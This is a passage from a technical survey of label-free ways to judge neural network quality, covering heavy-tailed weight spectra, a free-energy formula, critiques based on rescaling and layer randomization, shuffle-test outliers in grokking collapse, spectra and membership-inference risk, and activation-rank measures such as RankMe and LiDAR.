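The shape measures also had limits. Heavier tails went with better translations among well-tuned models, but the relationship could reverse among poorly tuned ones. Yang and colleagues also examined 51 downloaded language models. They assumed that larger models in each series were better, and no measure had a particularly strong rank correlation with that order. In a grid of 24 small BERT models, one shape measure correctly ranked wider networks higher but wrongly ranked shallower networks above deeper ones.

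A network's weights contain information about its accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), predictors trained on simple weight statistics ranked image classifiers by accuracy almost perfectly (R² above 0.98), and the researchers released 120,000 networks for further work. But such a predictor has to learn from many networks whose accuracy is already known. Finding one formula that works without those examples is harder.

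### A free-energy formula for the final layer

Weighted alpha began as an empirical observation. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* tries to derive a better measure from Bayesian statistics. The researchers split a network into its final weight matrix W and everything before it, which turns each input into a list of features. They ask how probable the training answers would be, given those features, if the final matrix were drawn at random from a bell curve. Features score well if many final matrices would give the right answers. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, so lower values are better.

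Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. The researchers remove this requirement by assuming that the network fits its training targets exactly and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. What remains of the data is then the same for all models trained on the same dataset and drops out of comparisons between them. For a final layer with m outputs, where λ₁ to λₘ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the formula becomes

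F = (c/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/c).

The constant c sets how strongly the method favours small weights in advance. The first sum penalizes large eigenvalues, and the second penalizes eigenvalues close to zero. For a given matrix, F is lowest when c equals one divided by the average eigenvalue. With that choice, the formula reduces to

F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the m-th root of their product.

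For eigenvalues of 1, 1, 4 and 4, A is 2.5 and G is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. The ratio is 1.25, and F is 1.419 + 0.112, or about 1.53. Four equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of 1 and the lowest possible F, 1.42. Eigenvalues of 0.01, 1, 4 and 4.99 also have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, but the smallest one lowers G to 0.67, and F rises to 2.08. The free energy therefore depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, which a tail exponent leaves out.

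### What the formula implies about heavy tails

If equal eigenvalues are best, it isn't obvious why heavy-tailed networks should do well. To study this, the researchers describe trained layers with the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution. In an ordinary random matrix, eigenvalues repel each other, which keeps them within the Marchenko-Pastur edges. The high-temperature version weakens this repulsion, so the eigenvalues spread further and the tail becomes heavier.

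The parameter κ (kappa) measures the strength of the repulsion. In the simplest version of the model, the paper's formulas imply that the variance of the eigenvalues is 1 + 2/κ times that of a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum with the same mean and matrix shape. The variance is therefore twice as large when κ is 2, but only 10% larger when κ is 20. As κ grows without limit, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law.

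The researchers proved that, for any fixed κ and c, one value of what they call the heaviness minimizes the free energy in this model. The heaviness is proportional to the mean eigenvalue, so this result concerns the size of the weights as much as the shape of the tail. They also proved that once the heaviness is at its best value, raising κ always lowers the free energy further. At a fixed mean, a lighter tail is therefore better, which is nearly the opposite of the usual claim that heavier tails mean better models.

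In the model, free energy is lowest for the Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, which is the spectrum of an untrained layer. According to the paper, a random layer generally won't fit a complex training set, so the formula applies only to networks that have fitted their training data. Among those, it favours spectra as close to random as the task allows. The free energy is therefore unsuitable for finding undertrained layers. In one experiment with randomly shuffled labels, it did not distinguish untrained networks from trained ones, but it tracked test error once the network had fitted its training data.

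### How well the free energy ranks models

The researchers compared the free energy with published accuracy, setting c from each model's weights so that the free energy could be computed without labels. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if accuracy always rises as free energy falls, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was −0.71 for image classifiers from the torchvision library, −0.66 for the Pythia language models and −0.77 for the Qwen3.5 language models.

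Each language result rests on six models. If six models were ranked at random, a correlation of −0.77 or stronger in the predicted direction would occur about 5% of the time, and one of −0.66 or stronger about 9%. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters for Pythia. Larger models usually perform better, so ranking them by parameter count alone would be a useful baseline. The results also required a variant of the formula that, strictly speaking, can't compare models whose final layers receive different numbers of features.

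The method failed on vision transformers and on networks that use dropout just before the final layer, and the torchvision figure leaves out both. Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training. The researchers suggest that it prevents the final weights from developing complex correlations, and that a vision transformer may not divide cleanly into features and a final layer. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the failures.

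The paper also reports how older statistics performed on the same collections. Negative values mean that the statistic ranked the models in the predicted direction:

| Image classifiers | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current torchvision weights, without the two failing classes | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
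| Networks with dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

No statistic works in all four rows. In most rows, more accurate models tended to have higher average alphas, the opposite of the expected relationship. Weighted alpha ranks the models from the 2020 study well but fails on the current collection. The wider range of architectures in the current collection doesn't fully explain this failure, because among the ResNets alone, the correlation for weighted alpha went from −1.00 with the original weights to −0.20 with the current ones. The researchers suspect that developers have since tuned the weights so finely for accuracy that they have become over-regularized. Whatever the cause, a change in training practice was enough to break one of the best-supported correlations in the field. The free energy held up better among the ResNets,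 with a correlation of −0.90 for the original weights and −1.00 for the current ones.

### Training curves that need test data

The paper's most striking correlations come from single training runs of ResNet-50 classifiers, which lasted 200 epochs on two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Free energy correlated with test error at 0.927 and 0.984, which suggests that developers could use it to detect overfitting during training.

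For these curves, however, the researchers set c from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error and kept it fixed for the whole run. Finding that epoch requires a labelled test set. When they set c from the current weights at each epoch, the correlation for image classifiers was very poor. They leave choosing c in advance to future work.

Much of the agreement between F and test error also follows from how c was chosen. For a spectrum of fixed shape, F is lowest when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c, so setting c from the best epoch places the minimum of F at or near that epoch. The fitted κ stayed roughly constant in these runs while the heaviness fell steadily, so F had to fall before the best epoch and rise after it, much as the test error did. The same choice of c explains the finding that test error is lowest when the heaviness reaches its theoretical optimum. The two must occur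 at the same epoch if the fitted distribution has the same mean as the observed eigenvalues.

In the Pythia language models, both ways of setting c gave strong correlations with test loss, 0.986 and 0.965. This use needs no labels, but it is an easier test because the loss mostly fell during training, and any quantity that moves steadily in one direction will correlate with it. The result also depends on the layer. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the free energy of most query-key matrices, which help the model decide which words to combine, correlated strongly with performance in the wrong direction.

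### Changing the weights but not the function

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* argues that the whole approach is mistaken. Even if good models tend to have good spectra, a model with a good spectrum need not be good. The paper's method is to change a network's weights while keeping its behaviour the same. A statistic that changes greatly under this procedure can't measure how well the network works.

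The paper's proof concerns a network with two weight matrices separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying every weight in the first matrix by 10 and dividing every weight in the second by 10 leaves the output unchanged, because the second matrix cancels the tenfold increase in the activations between them. But the eigenvalues of the first matrix become 100 times as large, and those of the second become one hundredth as large. Using a different factor can make the norm of either layer as large or as small as desired. The same is true of weighted alpha.

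The paper adds that averaging over the layers doesn't help. This is too strong for the average logarithm of the norm, one of the statistics that Martin and colleagues used. If both layers have a largest eigenvalue of 4, the rescaling changes these to 400 and 0.04, but their product is still 16, so the average logarithm stays the same. Weighted alpha changes if the layers have different alphas. With alphas of 2 and 4 and logarithms to base 10, it drops from 1.81 to −0.19. Many modern networks also have a normalization step after a layer, which cancels any rescaling of that layer alone. In those networks, rescaling can give even the average logarithm any value.

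The proof doesn't apply to alpha and stable rank because they don't depend on the size of the weights. It also doesn't apply to the free energy when c comes from the weights.

Rescaling individual neurons can also change these statistics without changing the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Suppose two neurons each connect to one input and one output, and the incoming and outgoing weight matrices both have eigenvalues of 1 and 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the incoming eigenvalues to 100 and 1 and the outgoing ones to 0.01 and 1. For each matrix, the stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01, and the ratio A/G in the free energy rises from 1 to 5.05.

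These constructions prove that a spectrum doesn't determine how well a network generalizes. They don't rule out a useful correlation among normally trained networks, because ordinary training seldom produces such extreme rescalings.

### Replacing trained layers with random ones

The paper tested alpha using an earlier observation that some layers of a trained network can lose everything they have learned with little effect on accuracy. It replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with that layer's weights from before training (re-initialization) or with a fresh random draw from the same distribution (re-randomization).

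The first experiment used 100 small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Their average test accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8. Re-initializing the fourth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, while re-initializing the first lowered it by 40. Re-randomizing any layer of a network reduced its accuracy to chance. Yet alpha covered a similar, wide range in all these cases, and its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

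A measure that used data did much better. The researchers ran test images through the original and the replaced layer and counted how often a neuron was active in one but not in the other. The rate of disagreement had a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. This measure requires the original layer, so an examiner who has only one model can't use it.

The paper repeated the re-randomization test on larger published models, with ten random draws for each layer. The average rank correlation between alpha and accuracy was 0.006 for the image classifier ResNet34, −0.036 for a vision transformer (ViT), −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large. The averages for some types of layer show why:

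| Model | Randomized layer | Alpha afterwards | Accuracy before | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | First convolution in a block | 22.6 | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT | Attention input | 18.0 | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-2 | Attention input | 16.6 | 39.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | Attention input | 22.9 | 43.9% | 43.6% |

For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. Randomizing a layer gives it a very high alpha, whether the change ruins the model's performance or hardly affects it.

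### An untrained layer is not the same as a bad model

These replacements preserve the network's function only approximately, although the paper treats them as function-preserving. GPT-2 Large lost only 0.3 points of accuracy when one attention input was random. But in the billion-parameter Pythia model, re-initializing a layer of the same kind lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 42.2%, and re-initializing the first matrix of a feed-forward block lowered it to 33.3%. Even on MNIST, where re-initializing the fourth layer left about 97% of predictions unchanged, the network's output probabilities shifted noticeably. The per-neuron rescaling gives a cleaner argument because it preserves the function exactly.

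The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence against alpha than they seem, because each one compares random layers only with other random layers. Martin and Hinrichs found that a fitted alpha above 6 is a poor guide to the true exponent, so most of the difference between a random layer with an alpha of 12 and one with an alpha of 25 is noise and shouldn't be expected to predict accuracy. Heavy-tail theory implies only that all these layers look untrained, which is correct.

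On this narrower question, the paper's own data give alpha a fairly good result. The researchers drew 10,000 random weight matrices for each of three layer types and counted how many had an alpha in the healthy range of 2 to 6:

| Random layer | Alpha between 2 and 6 | Alpha outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 512 by 512, fully connected | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| ResNet34 convolution | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| ViT attention output | 8.0% | 92.0% |

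The rule would therefore flag 83% to 94% of untrained layers of these types. It did worse on ResNet34's downsampling layers, which shrink the image between stages, because 43% of them still looked healthy after randomization. Partly trained layers should be harder to detect than random ones. And since 10–20% of the layers in sound models also lie outside the range, a 200-layer model with one untrained layer would also produce about 20 to 40 false alarms.

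Finding a faulty layer does not show whether the whole model still works. An examiner who flags a layer of random weights in ResNet34 and another in the vision transformer is right about both layers, but only the ResNet has stopped working. Averaging alpha over the model is even less informative because it can hide the faulty layer. ResNet34 has 37 weight matrices with an average alpha of 3.4. If the alpha of one matrix rises from that average to 22.6, the model's average rises only to about 3.9, which is well inside the healthy range, even though accuracy has fallen to 2.5%.

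### Training with a fixed spectrum

Replacing a layer after training does not show whether a network needs a heavy-tailed spectrum to learn. To test this, the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of its singular values and two sets of singular vectors. They fixed the singular values at the start and trained only the vectors, so alpha could not change.

The researchers trained MNIST networks with alphas fixed between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, and between 18 and 20. The paper reports no meaningful difference in accuracy among the three groups. The group with the highest alphas reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training. The researchers attribute this shortfall to the restriction itself.

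A related experiment removed the tail by setting all singular values to 1. Training only the singular vectors gave 95.5% accuracy, compared with 97.5% when everything was trained. Training only the singular values, with random vectors held fixed, gave 37.2%. On this task, most of the learning therefore happens in the singular vectors, which the spectrum does not include.

The paper offers another explanation for why trained models often have alphas between 2 and 6. When the researchers initialized networks with unusual spectra, their alphas after training depended strongly on their starting alphas. Networks that started above 6 still learned, and their alphas fell towards the usual range, though some good networks finished outside it. Those that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn. The usual range may be partly a by-product of standard initialization and the training algorithm.

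These experiments are good evidence that an alpha between 2 and 6 is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. But MNIST is a very easy task, and nobody has shown that a large language model could learn equally well with a fixed spectrum. A statistic can also be a useful symptom without being a cause. If successful ordinary training almost always produces heavy tails, their absence is a reason to investigate, even if special training can succeed without them.

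Supporters of heavy-tail theory had limited their claims before this critique. Yang and colleagues describe the theory as a way to predict the quality of state-of-the-art models, and say that its measures can move in the wrong direction for poorly trained ones. On that view, a network with a random layer in the middle is outside the theory's scope. But this limit makes the theory much less useful for finding hidden faults, because an examiner who already knew that a model was well trained would have less need for the test.

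## Overfitting and memorization: outliers in shuffled weights

A network that has memorized its training data can pass the usual tail-exponent test. Loftus's two networks, one trained on correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, both fitted more than 99% of their training images. On new images, the first scored 98.3% and the second 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. Yet the tail exponent, alpha, in the input layer was 2.1 for the first network and 3.5 for the second, so a rule that flags overfitting only when alpha is below 2 would flag neither.

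In the input layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues were outliers beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge after training on correct labels, compared with 76% after training on shuffled labels. Loftus's explanation is that learning a rule changes the weights strongly in a few directions, while memorizing changes them in many.

Results for effective rank are less consistent. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that it fell by 10.5% in the first weight matrix of networks that learned to generalize, but by only 1.1% in networks that memorized random labels. In the input layer Loftus studied, memorization lowered effective rank more than generalization did. Either measure requires a sound network of the same design for comparison, but Prakash and Martin's shuffle test does not.

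### Grokking and the collapse that can follow

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, but its test accuracy stays low for many more steps before climbing quickly. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, reported that after much longer training, test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed near 100%, a phase they call anti-grokking. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* distinguishes this phase, which occurs without any change to the training data, from "ungrokking", in which a network stops generalizing after retraining on a smaller dataset.

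The phenomenon provides a demanding test for a detector. Before grokking and after the collapse, a network has high training accuracy and poor test accuracy, so the accuracy curves look much the same. In their 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin studied three tasks:

- Recognizing handwritten digits: a three-layer network trained on only 1,000 MNIST images for 10 million steps. The researchers multiplied its starting weights by eight to delay generalization.
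- Modular addition: a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number.
- Combining facts: an eight-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type, trained on an invented set of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The task resembles inferring who employs Ann's mother from the facts that Beth is Ann's mother and that Acme employs Beth.

In modular addition, average test accuracy was 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% after the collapse began. The digit network ended at 50.3%.

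### The shuffle test

Prakash and Martin apply the following procedure to each layer, using the WeightWatcher tool:

1. Shuffle all the entries of the weight matrix at random.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to them.
3. Raise the upper edge slightly to allow for chance fluctuations in a finite matrix.
4. Count the eigenvalues beyond this corrected edge.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the counts.

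Shuffling the weights destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so the shuffled matrix should look like a random matrix. Martin and Hinrichs call the outliers that remain "correlation traps".

The digit network gave the clearest numbers. The first row below gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the eigenvalues of the shuffled weights and the fitted law. The first two rows describe one checkpoint per phase. The alphas are computed from the unshuffled weights and averaged over several runs.

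| Digit network | Before grokking | Best test accuracy | After collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, distance from fitted law | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
| First layer, outliers after shuffling | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| First layer, alpha | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second layer, alpha | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Outliers followed the same pattern in the other tasks. The modular-addition transformer had none in its eight weight matrices during the first two phases, but each matrix had between three and seven after the collapse. In the fact-combining model, outliers began to appear around the time the test loss started rising from its minimum. Alpha was less consistent across tasks. It fell below 2 when the digit network collapsed, but *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports that it typically rose in modular addition, to 3.1 in one layer.

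Prakash and Martin compared the layer with 1,000 random matrices of the same size to check whether the distance of 0.304 could be due to chance. Standard significance tables are unsuitable here because they assume independent observations. Eigenvalues are spaced more evenly than independent draws, so the tables make almost any random matrix look like an excellent fit. The layer was further from the law than all 1,000 matrices at the collapsed checkpoint, but its distance was typical of them at the two earlier checkpoints.

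The first of those earlier checkpoints is a weak control because it comes from step 140, when training accuracy had only begun to rise and the layer was still close to its random start. The modular addition network is a better control because it already fitted all its training examples before grokking. It had no outliers at that stage, which shows that the test can distinguish late collapse from early memorization. It also means that the test misses the most familiar kind of overfitting, in which a network memorizes its data and never generalizes. Prakash and Martin say they do not expect every kind of overfitting to produce outliers.

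One or two outliers are weak evidence of a fault, because a sound network can have them too. In a separate analysis of 15 checkpoints, the digit network averaged 2.3 outliers across its three matrices while it was generalizing, compared with 34.0 after the collapse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* lists one outlier in each of two layers at peak accuracy, while the later papers list none.

### What can survive shuffling

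Shuffling randomizes the positions of a matrix's values, so the resulting spectrum can depend only on the values themselves. An outlier therefore can't reveal a correlation between weights, despite the name "correlation trap". Two properties of the values can produce an outlier.

The first is a nonzero mean. Adding a constant to every entry adds a rank-one component to the matrix, and shuffling leaves that component unchanged. In an N by M matrix, it produces an outlier once the mean exceeds 1/(NM)^(1/4) standard deviations. The digit network's first layer is 784 by 200, so a mean of about 0.05 standard deviations is enough.

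A few extremely large weights can also produce outliers in a shuffled matrix. In *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters calculated the effect of one very large entry in an otherwise ordinary random matrix. The largest eigenvalue separates from the Marchenko-Pastur edge only when that entry exceeds (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations, which is 19.9 for the 784 by 200 layer. With unit variance, the edge is at 2.27, and a single entry of 30 would move the top eigenvalue to about 2.63. Biroli and colleagues had financial data in mind, where one freak daily return can create a large eigenvalue with "no information content".

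Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, proved that the top eigenvalue of a large matrix with independent, mean-zero entries follows the usual edge fluctuations if and only if the probability of an entry larger than s falls faster than 1/s⁴. Otherwise, very large entries keep appearing as the matrix grows, and the top eigenvalue can lie far beyond the edge.

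### What the controls settle

The entries of a shuffled matrix are not quite independent, because each value appears exactly as often as in the original. Prakash and Martin checked whether this matters by drawing the entries independently from the layer's values, with replacement. After the collapse, this gave an average of 33.8 outliers, compared with 34.0 for shuffling. The layer's values alone are therefore enough to produce the outliers, as the theory implies.

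Three further controls used 50 shuffles of one collapsed digit network, in which K stands for the number of outliers detected in each layer:

| Change to the weights | Outliers in the whole network |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 |
| Alter the K largest weights, by the same total amount as removing the outliers | 37.6 |
| Set the K largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

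Subtracting the mean weight hardly changed the number of outliers, so a shifted mean is not their main cause. This contradicts the two earlier papers, which attributed the outliers to a large shift in the mean.

The overall scale of the weights does not cause the outliers either. The fitted law adjusts to the variance of the weights, so multiplying a layer by a constant does not change the number of outliers. When the researchers varied the starting scale, the timing of the phases changed, but outliers still appeared only after the collapse began. The norm of the weights also rose in that experiment, from an average of 16.8 during generalization to 27.6 afterwards. A developer with saved checkpoints might have noticed the increase without random matrix theory, but an outsider with one model would not know what norm to expect.

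The evidence points more strongly to large weights as the source of the outliers, although Prakash and Martin conclude from the last two rows that the outliers are more complex than a few large weights. Setting about 38 of the network's 198,800 weights to zero removed 40% of the outliers. The remaining 60% could come from other large weights, since there may be more than K of them. Removing the largest also lowers the standard deviation, which brings more of the others above the threshold. Weights below the threshold can also combine if shuffling puts them in the same row or column. For example, two weights of 15 standard deviations act together like one of 21.2. A more decisive control would keep removing large weights until none could produce an outlier, alone or in combination.

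The distance of 0.304 fits this reading. Nine outliers among 200 eigenvalues could account for a distance of at most about 0.045, so the rest of the spectrum also deviated from the law. Since the mean does not explain this, the distribution of the weights must have become heavy-tailed more generally. The paper's histograms show extreme weights in all three layers after the collapse.

The shuffle test is thus best understood as a way of detecting extreme weights. Its advantage over simpler statistics is that its threshold follows from the size of the matrix. Prakash and Martin report that kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, tracked overfitting in the language model but not in modular addition. A direct count of weights above (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations would be a closer alternative, and it needs no shuffling. The random-matrix standard is also doubtful for small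 layers. The digit network's output layer has only ten eigenvalues, and an average of 5.5 of them counted as outliers in the experiment with different starting scales.

Extreme weights could accompany memorization, but they could also come from unstable training. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* mentions similar results in a similar network trained with very large learning rates. The final digit network also misclassified 8 of its 1,000 training images, which would be surprising if memorization were its only fault.

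### Ranking outliers with random inputs

An outlier need not be harmful. Prakash and Martin illustrate this with a theorem about linear regression, based on work by Jiping Li and Rishi Sonthalia. The data have c times as many input features as training examples, and their variance is 1 + γ times as large in one direction as in the others. This extra variance produces an outlier if γ is greater than √c. If the correct answer depends on that direction, the extra variance raises the error on new data when γ is below c(c − 2) and lowers it when γ is above. With c equal to 4, for example, an outlier appears once γ passes 2 but is harmful only until γ reaches 8, so the strongest outliers are harmless in this model. However, the theorem describes the spectrum of the data, so it is only an analogy for shuffled weights.

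To find out which outliers affect a network, the researchers remove them one at a time. They record the shuffle, suppress one outlier in the shuffled matrix, and return every entry to its original position. They feed the network random inputs before and after the edit. The digit network gets noise images with the same mean and variance as real images, and the transformers get random token sequences.

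The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, p and q, averaged over the inputs. With m as the average of p and q, it is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The score is zero if removing an outlier leaves the outputs unchanged, and about 0.10 if the removal changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each.

Prakash and Martin compared this score with the change in test error after removing each outlier. The rank correlations were 0.85 for 33 outliers in the digit network, 0.90 for 31 in the modular addition model and 0.71 for 51 in the fact-combining model. Random inputs gave a similar ranking to real images, with a correlation of 0.83 across 36 outliers in the final digit network. The score therefore seems to be a good guide to which outliers influence the outputs most.

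The divergence score is never negative, so it can't show whether an outlier's influence is good or bad. An outlier that the network depends on can score as high as one that damages it, and only a test with labelled data can distinguish them. The correlations all come from networks already known to have collapsed, so they show that the score can rank outliers within such a network, but not that a high score identifies an overfitted network.

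### Removing outliers during training

If the outliers were only a by-product of the collapse, removing them should not help. Prakash and Martin took the final digit network and trained it for 3,000 more epochs in three ways:

| Continued training | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy | Outliers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.8% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Editing the largest weights | 58.9% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
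| Removing the outliers | 64.5% | 100% | 2.2 |

Removing the outliers worked best, which is good evidence that they contributed to the damage. But editing the largest weights, matched in number and total size of change, produced about 60% of that gain, which again suggests that extreme weights are a large part of the problem. The extra benefit of removing the outliers may mean that they involve something beyond extreme weights, or only that removing them suppresses extreme weights more thoroughly.

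Neither method repaired the network. In the experiment with different starting scales, test accuracy averaged 89% during the generalizing phase, well above 64.5%. The comparison also uses just one collapsed checkpoint, so it provides little evidence of how often the repair would work.

With weight decay, the first layer of the digit network averaged 2.0 outliers after the collapse, compared with 7.5 without it, and test accuracy fell much less. This would be expected if extreme weights cause the problem, but weight decay also affects many other aspects of training.

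### Outliers in large language models

Prakash and Martin also ran the shuffle test on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. They found outliers in both, sometimes many in one layer. Nobody has shown that these outliers affect generalization. Prakash and Martin did not compute the random-input score for them or measure performance after removing them, and they describe the result as screening evidence only.

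A few unusual weights could explain such a finding. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, one weight out of 16 million would be enough to produce an outlier if it exceeded 63 standard deviations. To interpret the counts, researchers would need to know how common such weights are in large models that generalize well, and they can't learn that from the three small tasks. Prakash and Martin advise against using the counts as a general score for overfitting, quality or safety.

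### Weight spectra and privacy leakage

Memorization can also help an attacker guess whether a person's record was in a model's training data. One of the strongest such attacks, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's losses on the record are closer to the target model's. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, so Preen and Smith asked whether weight spectra could reveal with less computation which models leak this information.

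They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 images and another 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset of 58,310 rows. Each set covered every combination of 11 network shapes, two learning rates and two levels of weight decay. They attacked every network using LiRA with 64 imitation models. The table gives rank correlations with the attack's AUC and with its true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate of 0.001. Log alpha-norm combines the size of the eigenvalues with the shape of the tail.

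| Measure | AUC, images | AUC, table rows | TPR, images | TPR, table rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log alpha-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted overall attack success better than the generalization gap did, even though the gap requires labelled test data. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank was mainly a proxy for capacity, since larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks and larger networks can memorize more. If so, an examiner might learn as much from the number of weights. Only four networks in each set had the same shape, which limits any test of stable rank with size held constant.

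The attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate matters more in practice, because it shows whether an attacker can identify some people with confidence. Preen and Smith labelled a network as high-risk if that true positive rate exceeded 0.015, 15 times what guessing would achieve. Stable rank detected high-risk networks with an AUC of 0.67 on images but 0.29 on table rows, which is worse than chance. Alpha was steadier, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, and lower alpha indicated more risk. The generalization gap had AUCs of 0.47 on images and 0.79 on table rows.

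An AUC of about 0.75 might help an organization decide which models to attack first, but it is too low to justify releasing a model without running a proper attack on it. Combining stable rank with the generalization gap explained more of the variation in overall attack success than either did alone, but Preen and Smith fitted and evaluated these combinations on the same 44 networks. They also used only simple networks, two datasets and one attack. It is still unknown whether the correlations hold for transformers, or for a model whose size and training settings differ from those tested.

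## The rank of activations as a measure of representation quality

Activation spectra require inputs, but they are a more direct guide than weight spectra to what a network does with data. Researchers have developed them furthest for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled data and developers may have no labelled data to test it with.

### Collapse in self-supervised learning

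Joint-embedding methods make two altered views of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and train an encoder to give both views similar outputs. The encoder can satisfy this goal without learning anything by giving every image the same output, which is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, outputs differ between images but only along a few directions. Training methods include safeguards against collapse, such as pushing the outputs of different images apart (SimCLR) or penalizing low variance and correlated dimensions (VICReg). These safeguards can partly fail, and Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that the training loss is a poor guide to whether they have.

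Most of these methods add a small network called a projector after the encoder during training and discard it afterward. The encoder's outputs are called representations, and the projector's outputs are called embeddings.

Developers usually judge an encoder with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's outputs using labelled data. Collapse limits the probe because if the outputs vary in only five directions, the probe's scores can't vary in more than five either. Garrido and colleagues use this to argue that a higher rank raises the best accuracy a probe can reach on its training data, until the rank exceeds the number of classes. The argument doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on new images.

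### RankMe

RankMe is the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which has one row per image. For embeddings with 2,048 dimensions, 10,000 images were enough to reach more than 95% of the final value, so the measurement takes little enough compute to repeat during training.

Garrido and colleagues tested rank as a measure of quality on 110 image encoders, trained with five methods and a range of settings, and measured probe accuracy on 11 datasets. Within each method, encoders with a higher rank were usually more accurate. But some encoders with full rank did badly, so they describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

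They also used RankMe to choose training settings, by picking the encoder with the highest rank. Across nine searches, accuracy on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, was on average about 0.4 percentage points lower than when they chose by labelled accuracy. The loss was sometimes larger on other data, such as 4.6 points for one choice on a dataset of car models.

### Alpha-ReQ

Kumar Agrawal and colleagues proposed alpha-ReQ in 2022. It measures how quickly the eigenvalues of the activation covariance decay, assuming that the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−a), where a is the decay rate. At a decay rate of 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and at 2 it is a hundredth. To estimate a, the examiner plots the log of each eigenvalue against log i, fits a straight line and reverses the sign of the slope. Agrawal and colleagues argued that the best representations have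 a decay rate near 1, partly because of a theorem about linear models with infinitely many dimensions.

The decay rate is easy to confuse with the tail exponent of a weight matrix, since papers call both alpha. The tail exponent describes how the density of eigenvalues falls as their size increases. For an exact power law, a decay rate *a* corresponds to a tail exponent of 1 + 1/*a*, so the tail exponent rises as the decay rate falls. For example, lowering the decay rate from 1 to 0.5 raises the tail exponent from 2 to 3.

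Garrido and colleagues found no clear link between the decay rate and accuracy, and no sign that accuracy peaked at a decay rate of 1. The power law fitted the spectra of healthy embeddings well but failed on collapsed ones, which are the most important to identify. When they used alpha-ReQ to choose VICReg's learning rate, the selected encoder had 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.2% using RankMe and 68.6% using labels.

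Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) also found evidence against the theory in a larger test of 260 vision models, *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. Among models with a decay rate below 1, accuracy tended to fall on three datasets as the rate rose towards 1, whereas the theory predicts that it should rise. They add that the estimated rate depends on which eigenvalues the line is fitted to.

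### LiDAR

Thilak and colleagues object to any measure that uses only the covariance of the outputs, because multiplying the outputs by a suitable matrix can give them almost any spectrum. Safeguards against collapse may also lead an encoder to fill spare dimensions with arbitrary variation. Their alternative, LiDAR (linear discriminant analysis rank), counts only variation that distinguishes one image from another, after discounting variation between views of the same image.

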